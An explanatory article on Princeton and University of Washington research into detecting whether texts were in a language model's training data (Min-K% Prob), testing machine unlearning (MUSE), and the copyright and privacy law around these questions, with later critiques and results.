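# Princeton Language and Intelligence research on training-data detection, copyright and machine unlearning

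## The research group, the technical terms and the law

A large language model is a computer program that writes by predicting text one small piece at a time. Developers train these models on collections of up to trillions of words and word-pieces, and they rarely disclose what the collections contain. The collections almost certainly include copyrighted books and articles, as well as people's private details. A novelist or a newspaper might want to know whether a developer used their work, whether the developer can remove it from the finished model, and whether anyone can stop the model from reproducing it.

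In 2023 and 2024, researchers at Princeton University and the University of Washington, with colleagues elsewhere, published three studies, one each on the use of texts in training, their removal from a model and their reproduction in its output. *Detecting Pretraining Data from Large Language Models* (Shi, Ajith and colleagues, 2023) introduced Min-K% Prob, a method that estimates whether a text was in the training data from the words in it that the model rates least likely. *MUSE* (Lee, Huang and colleagues, 2024) tested eight ways of making a model "forget" a text against six criteria, some reflecting what the text's owner wants and some what the model's operator wants. *Evaluating Copyright Takedown Methods for Language Models* (Wei, Shi and colleagues, 2024) introduced CoTaEval, an evaluation that compares measures for keeping a trained model from producing text too close to a list of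 works.

The studies draw on one another. Lee and colleagues use the detector Min-K% Prob to measure one of their six criteria, so any weakness in it carries over into their test of forgetting. Wei and colleagues include forgetting methods among the measures they compare.

### Princeton Language and Intelligence and the three papers

Princeton Language and Intelligence (PLI) is a research initiative at Princeton University that studies large language models. It held its launch event on September 26, 2023, with the computer scientist Sanjeev Arora as its first director. The student newspaper, The Daily Princetonian (2023), reported that PLI set out to understand large AI models, help other academic disciplines use them, and study their social and ethical implications. Arora announced a $10 million computing budget at the launch. Princeton University's *AI at Princeton* describes the resulting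 cluster of 300 Nvidia H100 chips, which commercial laboratories were then competing to buy. Provost Jennifer Rexford told the student newspaper that much of PLI's mission lay in work that companies have little incentive to fund, including how language models ought to be evaluated and governed. Research into whether a company trained a model on a particular novel is a reasonable example of such work.

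Princeton has since grouped PLI with two other initiatives in a new Princeton Laboratory for Artificial Intelligence, directed by the cognitive scientist Tom Griffiths. Liu, in *Tom Griffiths named director of new interdisciplinary Princeton Laboratory for Artificial Intelligence*, described each initiative as "the academic equivalent of a start-up", which might grow, merge into another unit or give way to something else. In September 2026 the laboratory became one half of a larger academic unit, Data and Intelligent Systems. Griffiths and the political scientist Arthur Spirling direct that unit, and PLI continues inside it, according to Princeton University's *Princeton strengthens its support for AI and data science scholarship* (2026). Tom Rocks Maths' *Creating a Superhuman AI Mathematician with Sanjeev Arora* (2026) introduced Arora as PLI's director in January, before the September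 reorganisation, and an undated university page, *Sanjeev Arora*, gives him the same title.

All three papers are joint work with the University of Washington. The Princeton researchers list their affiliation as "Princeton University" and don't mention PLI, which leaves unclear how much of the work belongs to PLI.

| Study | Princeton authors | Other institutions | Where it appeared |
|---|---|---|---|
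| Shi and colleagues (Min-K% Prob) | Anirudh Ajith, Mengzhou Xia, Yangsibo Huang, Danqi Chen | University of Washington | International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), 2024 |
| Lee and colleagues (MUSE) | Yangsibo Huang, Sadhika Malladi | University of Washington, University of Southern California, University of Chicago, Google Research | Preprint, 2024 |
| Wei and colleagues (CoTaEval) | Boyi Wei, Yangsibo Huang, Kai Li, Peter Henderson | University of Washington | Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS), 2024 |

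Weijia Shi and Luke Zettlemoyer, both of the University of Washington, and Huang are authors of all three papers. Shi is a joint first author of each, and Huang is a joint first author of the second and third. The papers are therefore linked through Washington at least as much as through Princeton. Chiyuan Zhang, who is at Google Research according to the MUSE paper, worked on both MUSE and CoTaEval.

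The clearest tie to PLI is Danqi Chen, an associate director of the initiative according to the faculty page *Danqi Chen*. Chen co-wrote the detection paper but not the other two. Xia was Chen's doctoral student until 2025. Chen's group page, *Lab*, marks which of its postdoctoral researchers held PLI posts, and none of them co-wrote any of the three papers. "PLI research" is therefore a loose label for what was formally a collaboration between Princeton and Washington.

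### From token probabilities to evidence

Language models work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, a model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. After "The cat sat on the", it might give "mat" a probability of 0.5 and "harpsichord" one in a hundred thousand. Anyone with access to these probabilities can also run the model over an existing text and look up the probability it gave to each token that actually comes next. This is called the token probability, written p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁) for the i-th token.

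Researchers usually take the logarithm of each probability and add the results, because multiplying hundreds of small numbers soon gives a product too small to handle. A probability of 0.5 has a natural logarithm of about −0.7, and a probability of 0.01 has one of about −4.6. The closer the logarithm is to zero, the more predictable the token was. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, to make the tokens in the training texts more predictable. If a text was in the training data, its tokens may therefore have slightly higher probabilities than they would have otherwise.

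Memorisation is at the far end of that scale, where a model retains a training text closely enough to reproduce it. Lee and colleagues test for it by giving a model the opening of a passage and comparing the model's continuation with the real one. A model that fails to recite a novel may still have been trained on it. During pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, a model typically processes each text only once, and Shi and colleagues point out that this leads to much less memorisation than repeated passes would. A model can also reproduce a text it never memorised. In retrieval-augmented generation, software fetches documents when a user asks a question and adds them to the model's input, and the model may copy from them. A newspaper that finds its article in a chatbot's answer can't tell from the answer alone whether the model memorised the article or copied it from a retrieved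 document.

Membership inference means judging from a model's behaviour whether a given text was in its training data. Researchers call texts in the training data members and all other texts non-members. Formally, a detector h takes a text x and a model f and returns 1 for "member" or 0 for "non-member". Shi and colleagues assume black-box access, meaning the detector can obtain token probabilities but can't inspect the model's parameters or its training data. This is still more access than an ordinary chat window offers, since it displays words without their probabilities.

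Most detectors compute a score for each text and label it a "member" if the score passes some cutoff. But texts also differ in predictability for reasons unrelated to training. A formulaic press release may score high even if the model never trained on it, and a difficult poem may score low even if the model did. Researchers test detectors on texts whose status they know, and commonly summarise the result as an AUC ("area under the curve"). The AUC is the chance that the detector scores a randomly chosen member higher than a randomly chosen non-member. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1.0.

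For example, three members might score −3.1, −4.0 and −5.2, and three non-members −4.6, −5.9 and −6.3. There are nine ways to pair a member with a non-member, and the member has the higher score in eight of them, all except −5.2 against −4.6. The AUC is therefore 8/9, or about 0.89.

An AUC covers every possible cutoff, but anyone making an accusation has to choose one. In the example, a cutoff of −4.5 flags two of the three members and no non-members. Lowering it to −5.5 flags all three members but also one non-member. Shi and colleagues therefore also report the share of members their detector catches when it wrongly flags only 5% of non-members.

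Even that figure is not the probability that a flagged text was in the training data, which also depends on the share of members among the texts tested. For example, if a detector flags 20% of members and 5% of non-members, then in a set of 1,000 texts with 100 members it would flag 20 members and 45 non-members. Fewer than a third of the flagged texts would have been in the training data. If 500 of the texts were members, the share would be 80%.

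An AUC can also be high because of a distribution shift, meaning that the member and non-member texts themselves differ. If the members in a test are all old articles and the non-members are all new ones, a detector can separate them by date and topic without detecting any trace of training. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that, in their own setting, a model that never trained on either group can still produce an AUC somewhat away from 0.5.

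Machine unlearning means changing a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never processed certain data. The data to remove is the forget set, and the training data to keep is the retain set. A holdout set contains similar texts that the model never trained on, for comparison. The sure way to unlearn is to train a new model from scratch on the retain set alone. This is usually too expensive, so practical methods approximate it. Researchers judge these methods by how closely the altered model's behaviour matches that of a retrained model.

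### The legal concepts

Copyright gives an author control over reproduction, which means making copies of the work. Reproduction can occur when a developer copies texts to assemble a language model's training data, and again if the model outputs passages from those texts. Evidence that a novel was in the training data is relevant to the developer's copying, but it doesn't establish that the model ever gave a user a passage from the novel.

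In the United States, a developer accused of copying can claim fair use, a defence that permits some use of protected work without the owner's permission. Courts weigh the purpose of the use, the nature of the work, how much of it was used and the effect on its market. Wei and colleagues, drawing on legal scholarship, write that developers generally face less legal risk, and are more likely to have a fair use defence, when their models' outputs are not substantially similar to the training data.

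Substantial similarity is the US test for whether one work takes too much protected expression from another. A close paraphrase of a chapter may infringe without matching it word for word, and a filter that blocks only exact strings of words could let it through. Because the test requires judgment, any automatic measure of overlap between two texts can only approximate it.

Copyright does not protect facts. The US Supreme Court applied this rule in *Feist Publications v. Rural Telephone Service* (1991), which held that the names and numbers in a telephone directory were facts and that the publisher did not come to own them by gathering them. Wei and colleagues give the example of a news article which mentions that Barack Obama was the 44th president. The newspaper may object if a model recites the article, but it has no claim over that fact. Wei and colleagues count the loss of facts from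 a protected text as damage, whereas Lee and colleagues count it a success when a model can no longer answer questions about a text it was meant to forget. A copyright owner has no right to make a model unable to answer such questions, but a person who wants private information removed may want that.

The word "takedown" comes from the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), a US law of 1998. Under its notice-and-takedown system, a copyright owner notifies an online service that a user has posted infringing material. The service can avoid liability by removing the material promptly, provided it meets the law's other conditions. The system depends on there being an identifiable item to delete, but a language model does not store a memorised passage as a separate file. Wei and colleagues use the word for any measure, applied after training, that stops a model from producing text too similar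 to listed works. They stress that "copyright takedown" in this sense is not a legal term and that, when they wrote, most countries did not yet require developers to offer it.

The right to erasure comes from a different law, the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). With conditions and exceptions, it lets people have an organisation delete their personal data, meaning information about an identifiable person. A novelist might invoke it over biographical details, but writing a novel doesn't make the whole text the novelist's personal data. Lee and colleagues cite both the GDPR and copyright lawsuits as reasons to develop unlearning, although the two protect different interests. To illustrate the privacy interest, they describe a patient whose record helped to train a diagnostic model. If an outsider can still detect that the record was in the training data, the outsider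 may learn that the patient has the disease, even when the model reveals nothing else from the record.

Deadlines make erasure harder still. The GDPR normally allows an organisation one month to act on a request. Lee and colleagues imagine that Alice asks a developer to remove her data and, 31 days later, Bob asks for the same. The developer can't delay Alice's request to handle both together, so it has to unlearn her data first and then repeat the procedure for Bob on the altered model.

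## Min-K% Prob: detecting whether a text was used in training

Novelists usually need some evidence that a developer used their novel before they can complain that it was copied. Min-K% Prob is a way to look for that evidence in the model's behaviour, without any records from the developer.

### How the score works

Most words in any text are easy to predict. A model gives "upon" a high probability after "once" whether or not it trained on the story, so that word is poor evidence of training. Shi and colleagues instead look at the words that are hardest to predict. They hypothesize that an unseen text tends to contain a few words to which the model gives very low probabilities, and that a training text contains fewer of them because training has raised those probabilities.

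To compute the score, feed the text to the model and take the logarithm of each token probability. Keep the k% of tokens with the lowest values, discard the rest and average what remains. If the average is above a chosen threshold, classify the text as a member. In symbols:

Min-K% Prob(x) = (1/E) × Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

The sum runs over the k% of tokens with the lowest probabilities, and E is the number of those tokens. Shi and colleagues tried values of k from 10 to 50 on separate validation data, found that 20 worked best and used it in all their experiments. Some earlier detectors needed a second model, trained on data similar to the first model's, to estimate how difficult a text was. Much of Min-K% Prob's appeal is that it doesn't need a second model, since outsiders rarely know what data would be similar.

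The invented sentence "Once upon a time there was a melancholy tax inspector" has ten tokens if each word is one token. With k = 20, its Min-K% Prob score depends only on the two least likely tokens.

| | "melancholy" | "tax" | Other eight, total | Min-K% score | Average of all ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model that never trained on the sentence | −6 | −4 | −4.2 | −5 | −1.42 |
| Model that trained on it | −2.5 | −1.5 | −4.2 | −2 | −0.82 |

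The score rises by 3, while the average over all ten tokens rises by only 0.6. A threshold of −3 would separate the two cases. The example assumes the hypothesis is true, since training raised the probabilities of only the two hardest tokens. A more predictable sentence might score −2 in either model, so the score means little until someone compares it with the scores of similar texts that the model certainly didn't train on, and such texts turned out to be hard to find.

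### The WikiMIA and Books3 tests

Shi and colleagues used dates to find text likely to be in a model's training data and text that couldn't be. A model can't have trained on a page about an event that happened after its training ended. Their benchmark, WikiMIA, therefore uses 394 Wikipedia pages about events from 2023 onwards as non-members, or texts outside the training data. Another 394 event pages from before 2017 serve as members, or texts in the training data, because many models trained on copies of Wikipedia. The researchers cut the pages to between 32 and 256 words and also tested versions that ChatGPT had paraphrased.

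Across five models, Min-K% Prob had an average AUC of 0.72, compared with 0.67 for plain perplexity, the best of the older methods. Perplexity depends on the average log-probability of all the tokens, as in the last column of the table. Shi and colleagues describe the gain over perplexity as 7.4%, a relative figure. Detection was easier with longer texts and larger models.

Shi and colleagues then tested the commercial model text-davinci-003 from OpenAI, which they call GPT-3. To set a threshold, they took 100 excerpts of 512 words from each book in two groups: 50 books that ChatGPT was already known to have memorised and 50 first published in 2023. Min-K% Prob separated the groups with an AUC of 0.88, against 0.84 for perplexity. They chose the threshold that classified the most excerpts correctly and applied it to 100 titles from Books3, a part of the public training dataset the Pile that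 contains copyrighted books. The method flagged more than half of the excerpts as GPT-3 training data for nearly 90% of the titles, and every excerpt for seven of them. They called this strong evidence that GPT-3 had trained on copyrighted books.

### Is the detector picking up the date?

In both tests, the non-members are newer than the members, so the results may reflect a distribution shift. A model whose training ended in 2022 will give low probabilities to names and events from 2023, regardless of which older pages it trained on.

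*Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (Duan, Suri and colleagues, 2024), whose authors include Weijia Shi and Luke Zettlemoyer, who also worked on Min-K% Prob, removed the date difference. It used the Pile, which has separate training and test portions, and the Pythia models, which were trained only on the training portion. On Wikipedia text from the two portions, Min-K% Prob had an AUC of about 0.52 for the largest model and slightly less for smaller ones. None of the five methods tested reached 0.6 on any source except computer code.

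Duan and colleagues give two reasons. Pretraining usually makes a single pass over an enormous dataset, and unseen text overlaps heavily with training text. On average, 32.5% of the seven-word sequences in an unseen Wikipedia passage also appeared in the training data, which makes it less clear what "unseen" means.

In *LLM Dataset Inference*, Maini, Jia and colleagues (2024) report the same fall, from about 0.7 on WikiMIA to about 0.5 on Wikipedia text from the Pile. For a more direct check, they replaced WikiMIA's members with older Wikipedia text that the models had not trained on, and kept the post-2023 pages. With no members left in the test, Min-K% Prob should have scored 0.5, but it still scored about 0.7.

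Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, tested detection without using the language model. On WikiMIA, a rule that only looked for dates in the text identified 52.3% of members while wrongly flagging 5% of non-members. A simple classifier based only on which words a text contained identified 94.7%. The best published detector, which had access to a model, identified 43.2%. On the book data, the word classifier had an AUC of 0.914, compared with 0.88 for Min-K% Prob. Characters' names could have accounted for some of the classifier's performance, so Das and colleagues repeated the test with no author appearing in both the training and test data. The AUC was still 0.803.

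Min-K% Prob may detect more than dates, but a WikiMIA score can't show how much more, and the tests on matching text put that amount close to zero for ordinary pretraining. An experiment by Shi and colleagues suggests where the method works. They mixed 200 questions from each of several benchmarks into a small corpus of 27 million tokens, trained a model on it once, and held back 200 questions from each benchmark for comparison. With no date difference between the two sets, Min-K% Prob had an average AUC of 0.86. Perplexity had 0.84, so focusing on the hardest tokens added little. The result also depended on the size of the training steps. When they were a tenth as large, the AUC on one benchmark fell from 0.91 to 0.64.

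The percentages for individual titles are not good evidence that OpenAI trained GPT-3 on those books. The threshold separates books that ChatGPT had memorised from books published in 2023, so a book from 2010 that OpenAI never used could fall on either side of it. Checking this would require a control group of older books known to be absent from the training data, and the study has none.

The broader claim has better support, from evidence unrelated to the detector. In a letter to a federal court, OpenAI (2025) stated that GPT-3.5, the series that includes text-davinci-003, was the last of its models to train on books from the pirate library LibGen. OpenAI also said it trained GPT-3 on two datasets called Books1 and Books2. Neither dataset is Books3, and the letter doesn't confirm that OpenAI trained on any of the hundred titles.

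### Stronger attacks, newer detectors and pooled evidence

Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, tested whether a stronger detector than Min-K% Prob would succeed, using a method that needs much more compute. It trains many reference models, some with a given text and some without, and checks which group the target model resembles. They trained over 4,000 models with up to a billion parameters. When the target had made a single pass over a dataset of the size recommended for it, the AUC stayed below 0.7, and for the largest model it was 0.553. Repetition made detection easier, and in one model the AUC rose from 0.573 after one pass to 0.797 after ten.

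These averages hide a lot of instability in the results for individual texts. For many training texts, the method's chance of identifying them correctly was close to one half, and the result could change with the order in which the model processed its data. Hayes and colleagues regard their results as an upper bound on what methods requiring less computation could achieve in this setting. An outsider would struggle to use the compute-intensive method on a commercial model, since it requires training many comparable models on comparable data.

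Developers also train models after pretraining, for example on model answers to questions. In *WildTrace*, Zhang, Liu and Wei (2026) ran three such stages on Olmo 3, an open model with public training data, using more than 2.5 million examples. For non-members, they held back examples from the same sources. Min-K% Prob had an average AUC of 0.514, and the best of twelve methods had 0.529. The number of training examples seems to explain much of these low scores. In a smaller experiment, Min-K% Prob had an AUC of 0.80 when the model trained on 10,000 examples and 0.50 when it trained on 100,000. The researchers also used a perplexity detector to separate general questions from programming tasks, neither of which the model had trained on, and got an AUC of 0.908.

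Researchers still report progress on WikiMIA. *Gap-K%* (Kwak and Kim, 2026) measures how much less probable each actual token is than the model's top prediction. The method's average AUC is 0.77 to 0.78 on WikiMIA, depending on text length, but at most 0.586 on Wikipedia text from the two portions of the Pile. *Detecting Pretraining Data in Large Language Models from a Free-Energy Perspective* (Ke, Liu and colleagues, 2026) adjusts for the model's uncertainty at each token and reports 0.696 on WikiMIA, against 0.676 for Min-K% Prob. Its other main benchmark also splits texts by date, and its results on matching text are in an appendix. A gain of 0.02 on WikiMIA could mean only that a method is slightly better at recognising new text.

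The most promising reply to the sceptics is to judge many texts together. Copyright disputes often concern whole books or newspaper archives, and many weak signals can add up to a strong one. Suppose the scores of members and non-members follow two bell curves that overlap almost entirely, giving an AUC of 0.52. Averages vary less than single scores, so comparing averages of 500 independent scores reduces the overlap and raises the AUC to about 0.87.

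Puerto, Gubri and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Up Membership Inference*, found something like this in practice. They combined several detectors, including versions of Min-K% Prob, and pooled the results over progressively larger amounts of text from the Pile. These are their AUCs for a Pythia model with 6.9 billion parameters:

| Unit of text | Wikipedia | Scientific papers from arXiv |
|---|---|---|
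| Sentence | 0.507 | 0.501 |
| Paragraph | 0.523 | 0.528 |
| Document | 0.560 | 0.697 |
| 500 documents | 0.844 | 0.943 |

Pooling doesn't help a detector that has no signal at all. The AUC was 0.497 with 500 documents of computer code and 0.55 with general web pages. Pooling also amplifies any steady difference between two groups of text, including a difference in date or style, so the known non-members have to match the suspect texts closely. Puerto and colleagues had 1,000 known members and 1,000 known non-members to tune their method. A newspaper with a large archive and many similar unpublished articles might be able to supply the non-members, but a novelist with one book would find it much harder. The study didn't test Books3 because the Pile holds back too few of its books for comparison.

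### From detection to legal proof

A court that heard evidence from a detector would want to know its false-positive rate, which here is the chance that it would flag this particular text if the developer had trained the same model without it. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained*, argue that nobody can measure this rate for a commercial model. Measuring it would require training the model repeatedly without the text and counting how often the detector still flagged it. Outsiders don't know the rest of the training data or the exact procedure, and each run would be prohibitively expensive.

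The substitutes all have problems. Newer texts differ from older ones, as WikiMIA showed. Comparing texts from just before and just after the end of data collection works only for texts from that narrow window, and the developer may have copied the source in question much earlier.

Maini and colleagues suggest comparing a published work with the author's unpublished drafts, but the final version probably differs in quality from the drafts, and publication changes what other people write. Zhang and colleagues imagine that J. K. Rowling chose her hero's name at random and could equally well have called him Leo Osborne. A model trained on reviews and fan pages, but never on the novels, would still give higher probabilities to the text with "Harry Potter", so the comparison would wrongly indicate that the model had trained on the novels.

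I find this argument convincing as an objection to precise error rates, less so as a reason to ignore detectors altogether.

A score that is barely better than guessing on matching text would carry little weight in court, even though courts often consider evidence without a known error rate.

Zhang and colleagues propose three sounder methods. In the first, a publisher plants a canary, a meaningless random string, in its web pages. Suppose the publisher picks the string at random from 1,000 candidates, then ranks all 1,000 by the probability the model gives them. If the model never trained on the page, the planted string is equally likely to land at any rank, so it has a 1% chance of landing in the top ten. In general, the false-positive rate for a place in the top k of N candidates is at most k/N, and the test requires no retraining. The second method is a watermark, a faint statistical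 preference for certain words that a secret random key determines. The third is extraction, getting the model to reproduce a long passage that it would be very unlikely to produce by chance. Canaries and watermarks help only owners who added them before the developer collected the text, which rules out most books already in circulation.

In practice, plaintiffs have obtained their best evidence of training from developers' own records. In *Bartz v. Anthropic* (2025), a US federal court relied on documents and company admissions to rule on the use of books for training, without any technical analysis of the model's behaviour. Much of this material emerges through discovery, when each side in a lawsuit must hand over relevant evidence. The Authors Guild and writers including George R. R. Martin and John Grisham learned in discovery that OpenAI had deleted Books1 and Books2, two datasets believed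 to have held more than 100,000 books, according to ArcaMax. According to a lawyer's letter quoted in ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *OpenAI's proposed reply reveals more on Books 1, 2 datasets* (2025), OpenAI stopped training on them in late 2021 and deleted them in mid-2022. OpenAI says it has since recovered both. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Must Disclose Attorney Messages in Copyright Lawsuit* (2025) reported that in November 2025 a judge ordered the company to hand over its lawyers' internal messages about the deletion, because they might show that any infringement was wilful, which would increase the damages.

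Debevoise's *AI Discovery Battles Heat Up* (2025) describes a dispute over how much of a GPT-4 training dataset OpenAI should disclose in discovery. OpenAI offered only the documents of 20,000 words or more, and the plaintiffs argued that this would not reveal every infringement. A claim may also fail before the owner sees any records. Morgante (2025), in *Hidden Details of AI Training Data Set Creates Dilemma for Copyright Holders*, reports that a federal judge dismissed a group of authors' direct infringement claim that August, and asks how owners can prove use when developers keep their datasets secret. A reliable detector would be especially valuable before discovery.

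Disclosure laws don't always reveal whether a particular text was used in training. The European Union's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content, using an official template. This requirement took effect in August 2025, but providers of models already on the market by then have until August 2027 to comply. California's AB 2013, in effect since January 2026, requires developers of generative AI to post a high-level description of their datasets, including whether they contain copyrighted material. Neither law requires a list of every work, so a novelist may learn that a developer used books without learning whether it used theirs.

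Litigants have begun to dispute expert testing of models in court, though over memorisation rather than membership inference. In July 2026 the defendants in the Mosaic copyright case in San Francisco objected to a witness who had asked ChatGPT whether a model had memorised certain works (Mealey's, *Witness's Reliance On AI Means He Can't Be An Expert*, 2026). The following month, apparently in the same dispute, authors defended their expert's use of a language model for testing and argued that he easily met the standard for admissibility (Mealey's, *Authors*, 2026).

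## MUSE: testing whether a model has forgotten a text

If a developer agrees to remove a novel from a model, someone has to check that the removal worked. The altered model may still answer questions about the book even if it no longer reproduces its text, or it may have lost much other knowledge along with the book.

### The audit of "Who's Harry Potter"

Shi and colleagues tried such a check on a model that Microsoft researchers released in 2023. The researchers had trained Meta's Llama 2 chat model further, with substitute labels for certain tokens, to make it forget the content of the Harry Potter series.

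Shi and colleagues cut the first four novels into about 1,000 passages of 512 words and computed each passage's Min-K% Prob score in both the original and the altered model. They flagged a passage as one the model might not have forgotten if the two scores were within a factor of 1.15 of each other. This method flagged 188 passages, while the same comparison using perplexity flagged none. They then prompted the altered model with the first 200 words of each flagged passage and generated 20 continuations. For 10 passages, the model produced text that GPT-4 rated at least 4 out of 5 for similarity to the original.

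They also screened 1,000 questions about the series in the same way and flagged 103. On average, the altered model's answers to the flagged questions contained 23% of the words in the reference answers, compared with 10% for the other questions. Some answers were correct but cited an invented source. For example, one answer correctly described "Alohomora" as a spell that unlocks doors but attributed it to a "Magic for Good" series by another author.

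The audit gives both models the same text, so it avoids the date problem that undermined WikiMIA. But it can't show where the surviving knowledge came from, since a model could also learn from a fan site that Hedwig is an owl. The right comparison is with a copy of the model trained without the novels, which the audit didn't have.

### MUSE's set-up and six criteria

To make that comparison possible, Lee and colleagues took 7-billion-parameter models that had not been trained on the texts and fine-tuned them, or trained them further, on a small collection. They fine-tuned the target model on both the forget set and the retain set, and the retrained model on the retain set alone. Each unlearning method then altered the target model, ideally until it behaved like the retrained one.

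MUSE uses two collections of text. The news collection contains BBC articles published after August 2023, which the researchers divided at random into a forget set of 0.8 million tokens, a retain set of 1.6 million and a holdout set. In the books collection, the forget set is the Harry Potter novels and the retain set is pages from a fan wiki, since a developer might have to remove the novels but keep what other people wrote about them. Lee and colleagues later presented the benchmark at ICLR in April 2025.

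| Criterion | Who wants it | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| No verbatim memorisation | Data owner | Overlap between the model's continuation of a forget-set passage and the real one |
| No knowledge memorisation | Data owner | Overlap between the model's answers to questions about the forget set and the correct answers |
| No privacy leakage | Data owner | Whether Min-K% Prob can tell the forget set from the holdout set |
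| Utility preservation | Deployer | Answers to questions about the retain set |
| Scalability | Deployer | Change in utility as the forget set grows |
| Sustainability | Deployer | Change in utility over successive requests |

Overlap here means ROUGE-L, a score based on the longest series of words that two texts share in the same order, with gaps allowed. "The owl flew over the house" and "the owl sat on the house" share four of their six words in order, so they score 67 out of 100. Unrelated English sentences also share some words, so even a model that was never trained on a text will score above zero.

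The privacy score takes more explaining. Lee and colleagues compute an AUC for the forget set against the holdout set, but theirs runs in the opposite direction from the AUCs given so far. It is the chance that a random forget-set text looks less familiar to the model than a random holdout text. They then compare the unlearned model with the retrained one:

Privacy score = (AUC of unlearned model − AUC of retrained model) / AUC of retrained model

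On the news data, the retrained model's AUC was 0.47, close to guessing. If a method forgets too little, the forget set still looks more familiar than the holdout set and the AUC stays near 0. An AUC of 0 gives a score of (0 − 0.47)/0.47, or −100%. If a method forgets too much, the forget set looks less familiar than text the model has never seen. An AUC of 1 gives a score of (1 − 0.47)/0.47, or about +113%. This also leaks information, because an outsider who notices the gap can infer that someone removed the text. Lee and colleagues count scores from −5% to +5% as a pass.

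### How the unlearning methods work

Gradient ascent reverses ordinary training on the forget set, making each correct next token less probable. Its updates do not weaken as a passage becomes less probable, so they can keep lowering the passage's probability long after the model has stopped reproducing it verbatim, damaging everything else that depends on the same parameters.

Negative preference optimisation (NPO) adds a brake. Its loss for a passage x is

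−(2/β) × log σ(−β × log[f(x)/f₀(x)])

Here f(x) is the probability that the model now gives the passage, f₀(x) is the probability that the target model gave it, β is a constant that Lee and colleagues set to 0.1, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). Differentiating the loss shows that it pushes the passage's probability down 2σ(β × log[f(x)/f₀(x)]) times as strongly as gradient ascent does. This factor is 1 at the start, when the two probabilities are equal. It falls to 0.54 once the passage's log-probability has dropped by 10, and to about 0.01 after a drop of 50.

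To unlearn with task vectors, the researchers train a copy of the target model on the forget set until it overfits. They subtract the target's parameters from the copy's, then subtract the result from the target's parameters. The method that MUSE calls "Who's Harry Potter" uses the same kind of overfitted copy but applies the subtraction to token probabilities as the model generates text. If the target gives "Hogwarts" a probability of 0.4 and the copy gives it 0.6, subtracting the whole difference from 0.4 leaves 0.2.

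Gradient ascent and NPO have no built-in way to preserve the model's other abilities, so Lee and colleagues also combined each with one of two regularisers (extra terms in the training objective). One continues ordinary training on the retain set. The other penalises differences between the model's token probabilities on the retain set and the target model's. Using each method alone and with each regulariser gives six variants, and task vectors and Who's Harry Potter bring the total to eight methods.

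### What the methods achieved

These are some of the results on the news data. All the figures except privacy run from 0 to 100.

| Model | Verbatim recall | Knowledge | Privacy (%) | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target, before unlearning | 58.4 | 63.9 | −99.8 | 55.2 |
| Retrained | 20.8 | 33.1 | 0.0 | 55.0 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.0 | 0.0 | 5.2 | 0.0 |
| NPO with retain-set training | 1.2 | 54.6 | 105.8 | 40.5 |
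| NPO with drift penalty | 26.9 | 49.0 | −95.8 | 45.4 |
| Task vectors | 57.2 | 66.2 | −99.8 | 55.8 |
| Who's Harry Potter | 19.7 | 21.2 | 109.6 | 28.3 |

Plain gradient ascent removed the articles by breaking the model, which could no longer answer any questions about the retain set either. It also came closest to passing on privacy, probably because a broken model assigns about equally low probability to all text. NPO without a regulariser also ended with no utility, although its loss is designed to limit such damage.

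With retain-set training, NPO cut verbatim recall from 58.4 to 1.2, but the model could still answer most of the questions it could answer before. That might satisfy a newspaper worried about copied articles, but it would not satisfy a person who wanted a fact about themselves removed. The privacy score of 105.8 also means that the articles stood out as ones the model had been made to forget. Task vectors did almost nothing. The paper's introduction describes them as especially effective at removing memorisation, but its results on both collections contradict this.

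Lee and colleagues extended the news forget set from 0.8 million to 3.3 million tokens, and utility under gradient ascent, NPO and their variants was lowest at the largest size. When they split the larger set into four parts and removed them one after another, utility tended to fall with each request, and the developer of a popular model could expect far more than four requests.

Lee and colleagues define success as behaving like the retrained model, but they always treat lower scores on verbatim recall and knowledge as better, which is questionable. The retrained model scores 33.1 on knowledge without having seen the articles, so a method that drives the score to 0 has removed more knowledge than the model gained from the articles.

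### Does the privacy test work?

The privacy score depends on Min-K% Prob, which did little better than guessing on pretraining data once researchers matched the dates of the texts. The detector is more reliable on MUSE's news data because the forget and holdout articles come from a random split, so they don't differ systematically in date or topic. On the retrained model, which was trained on neither set, its AUC is 0.47, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing. On the target model, it separates the two sets almost perfectly.

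The separation is so clean partly because the task is easy. Shi and colleagues note that fine-tuning usually goes over a small dataset several times, which leaves a much stronger trace than pretraining does.

For text a model saw in pretraining, MUSE's privacy score could therefore be meaningless. Duan and colleagues found an AUC of 0.52 on matched Wikipedia text, which is 0.48 on MUSE's reversed scale. If the retrained model's AUC were 0.50, a developer who had removed nothing would score −4% and pass. Even where the detector works, a pass rules out only detection by this method.

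### Later methods and the choice of what to forget

Some newer methods do much better on the books than on the news. *GROM* (Batorski, Spurek and Swoboda, 2026) calculates a correction to a few of the model's layers directly instead of training it step by step. The correction has to leave a layer's output on retained text almost unchanged, steer its output on the forget set away from the actual next tokens, and stay small. These requirements form a least-squares problem with an exact solution, and the edit took about 20 seconds on the news data, compared with 42 minutes for NPO.

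On the book data, GROM reduced verbatim recall from 99.6 to 2.4 with a privacy score of −0.2, while utility fell from 67.0 to 65.6. On the news data, it also passed the privacy test, with a score of −3.8, but utility fell from 54.3 to 26.4, probably because the news forget and retain sets contain the same kind of article and share much of their vocabulary. GROM protects words that are common in both sets, and the news results were among those that worsened most when Batorski and colleagues turned this protection off.

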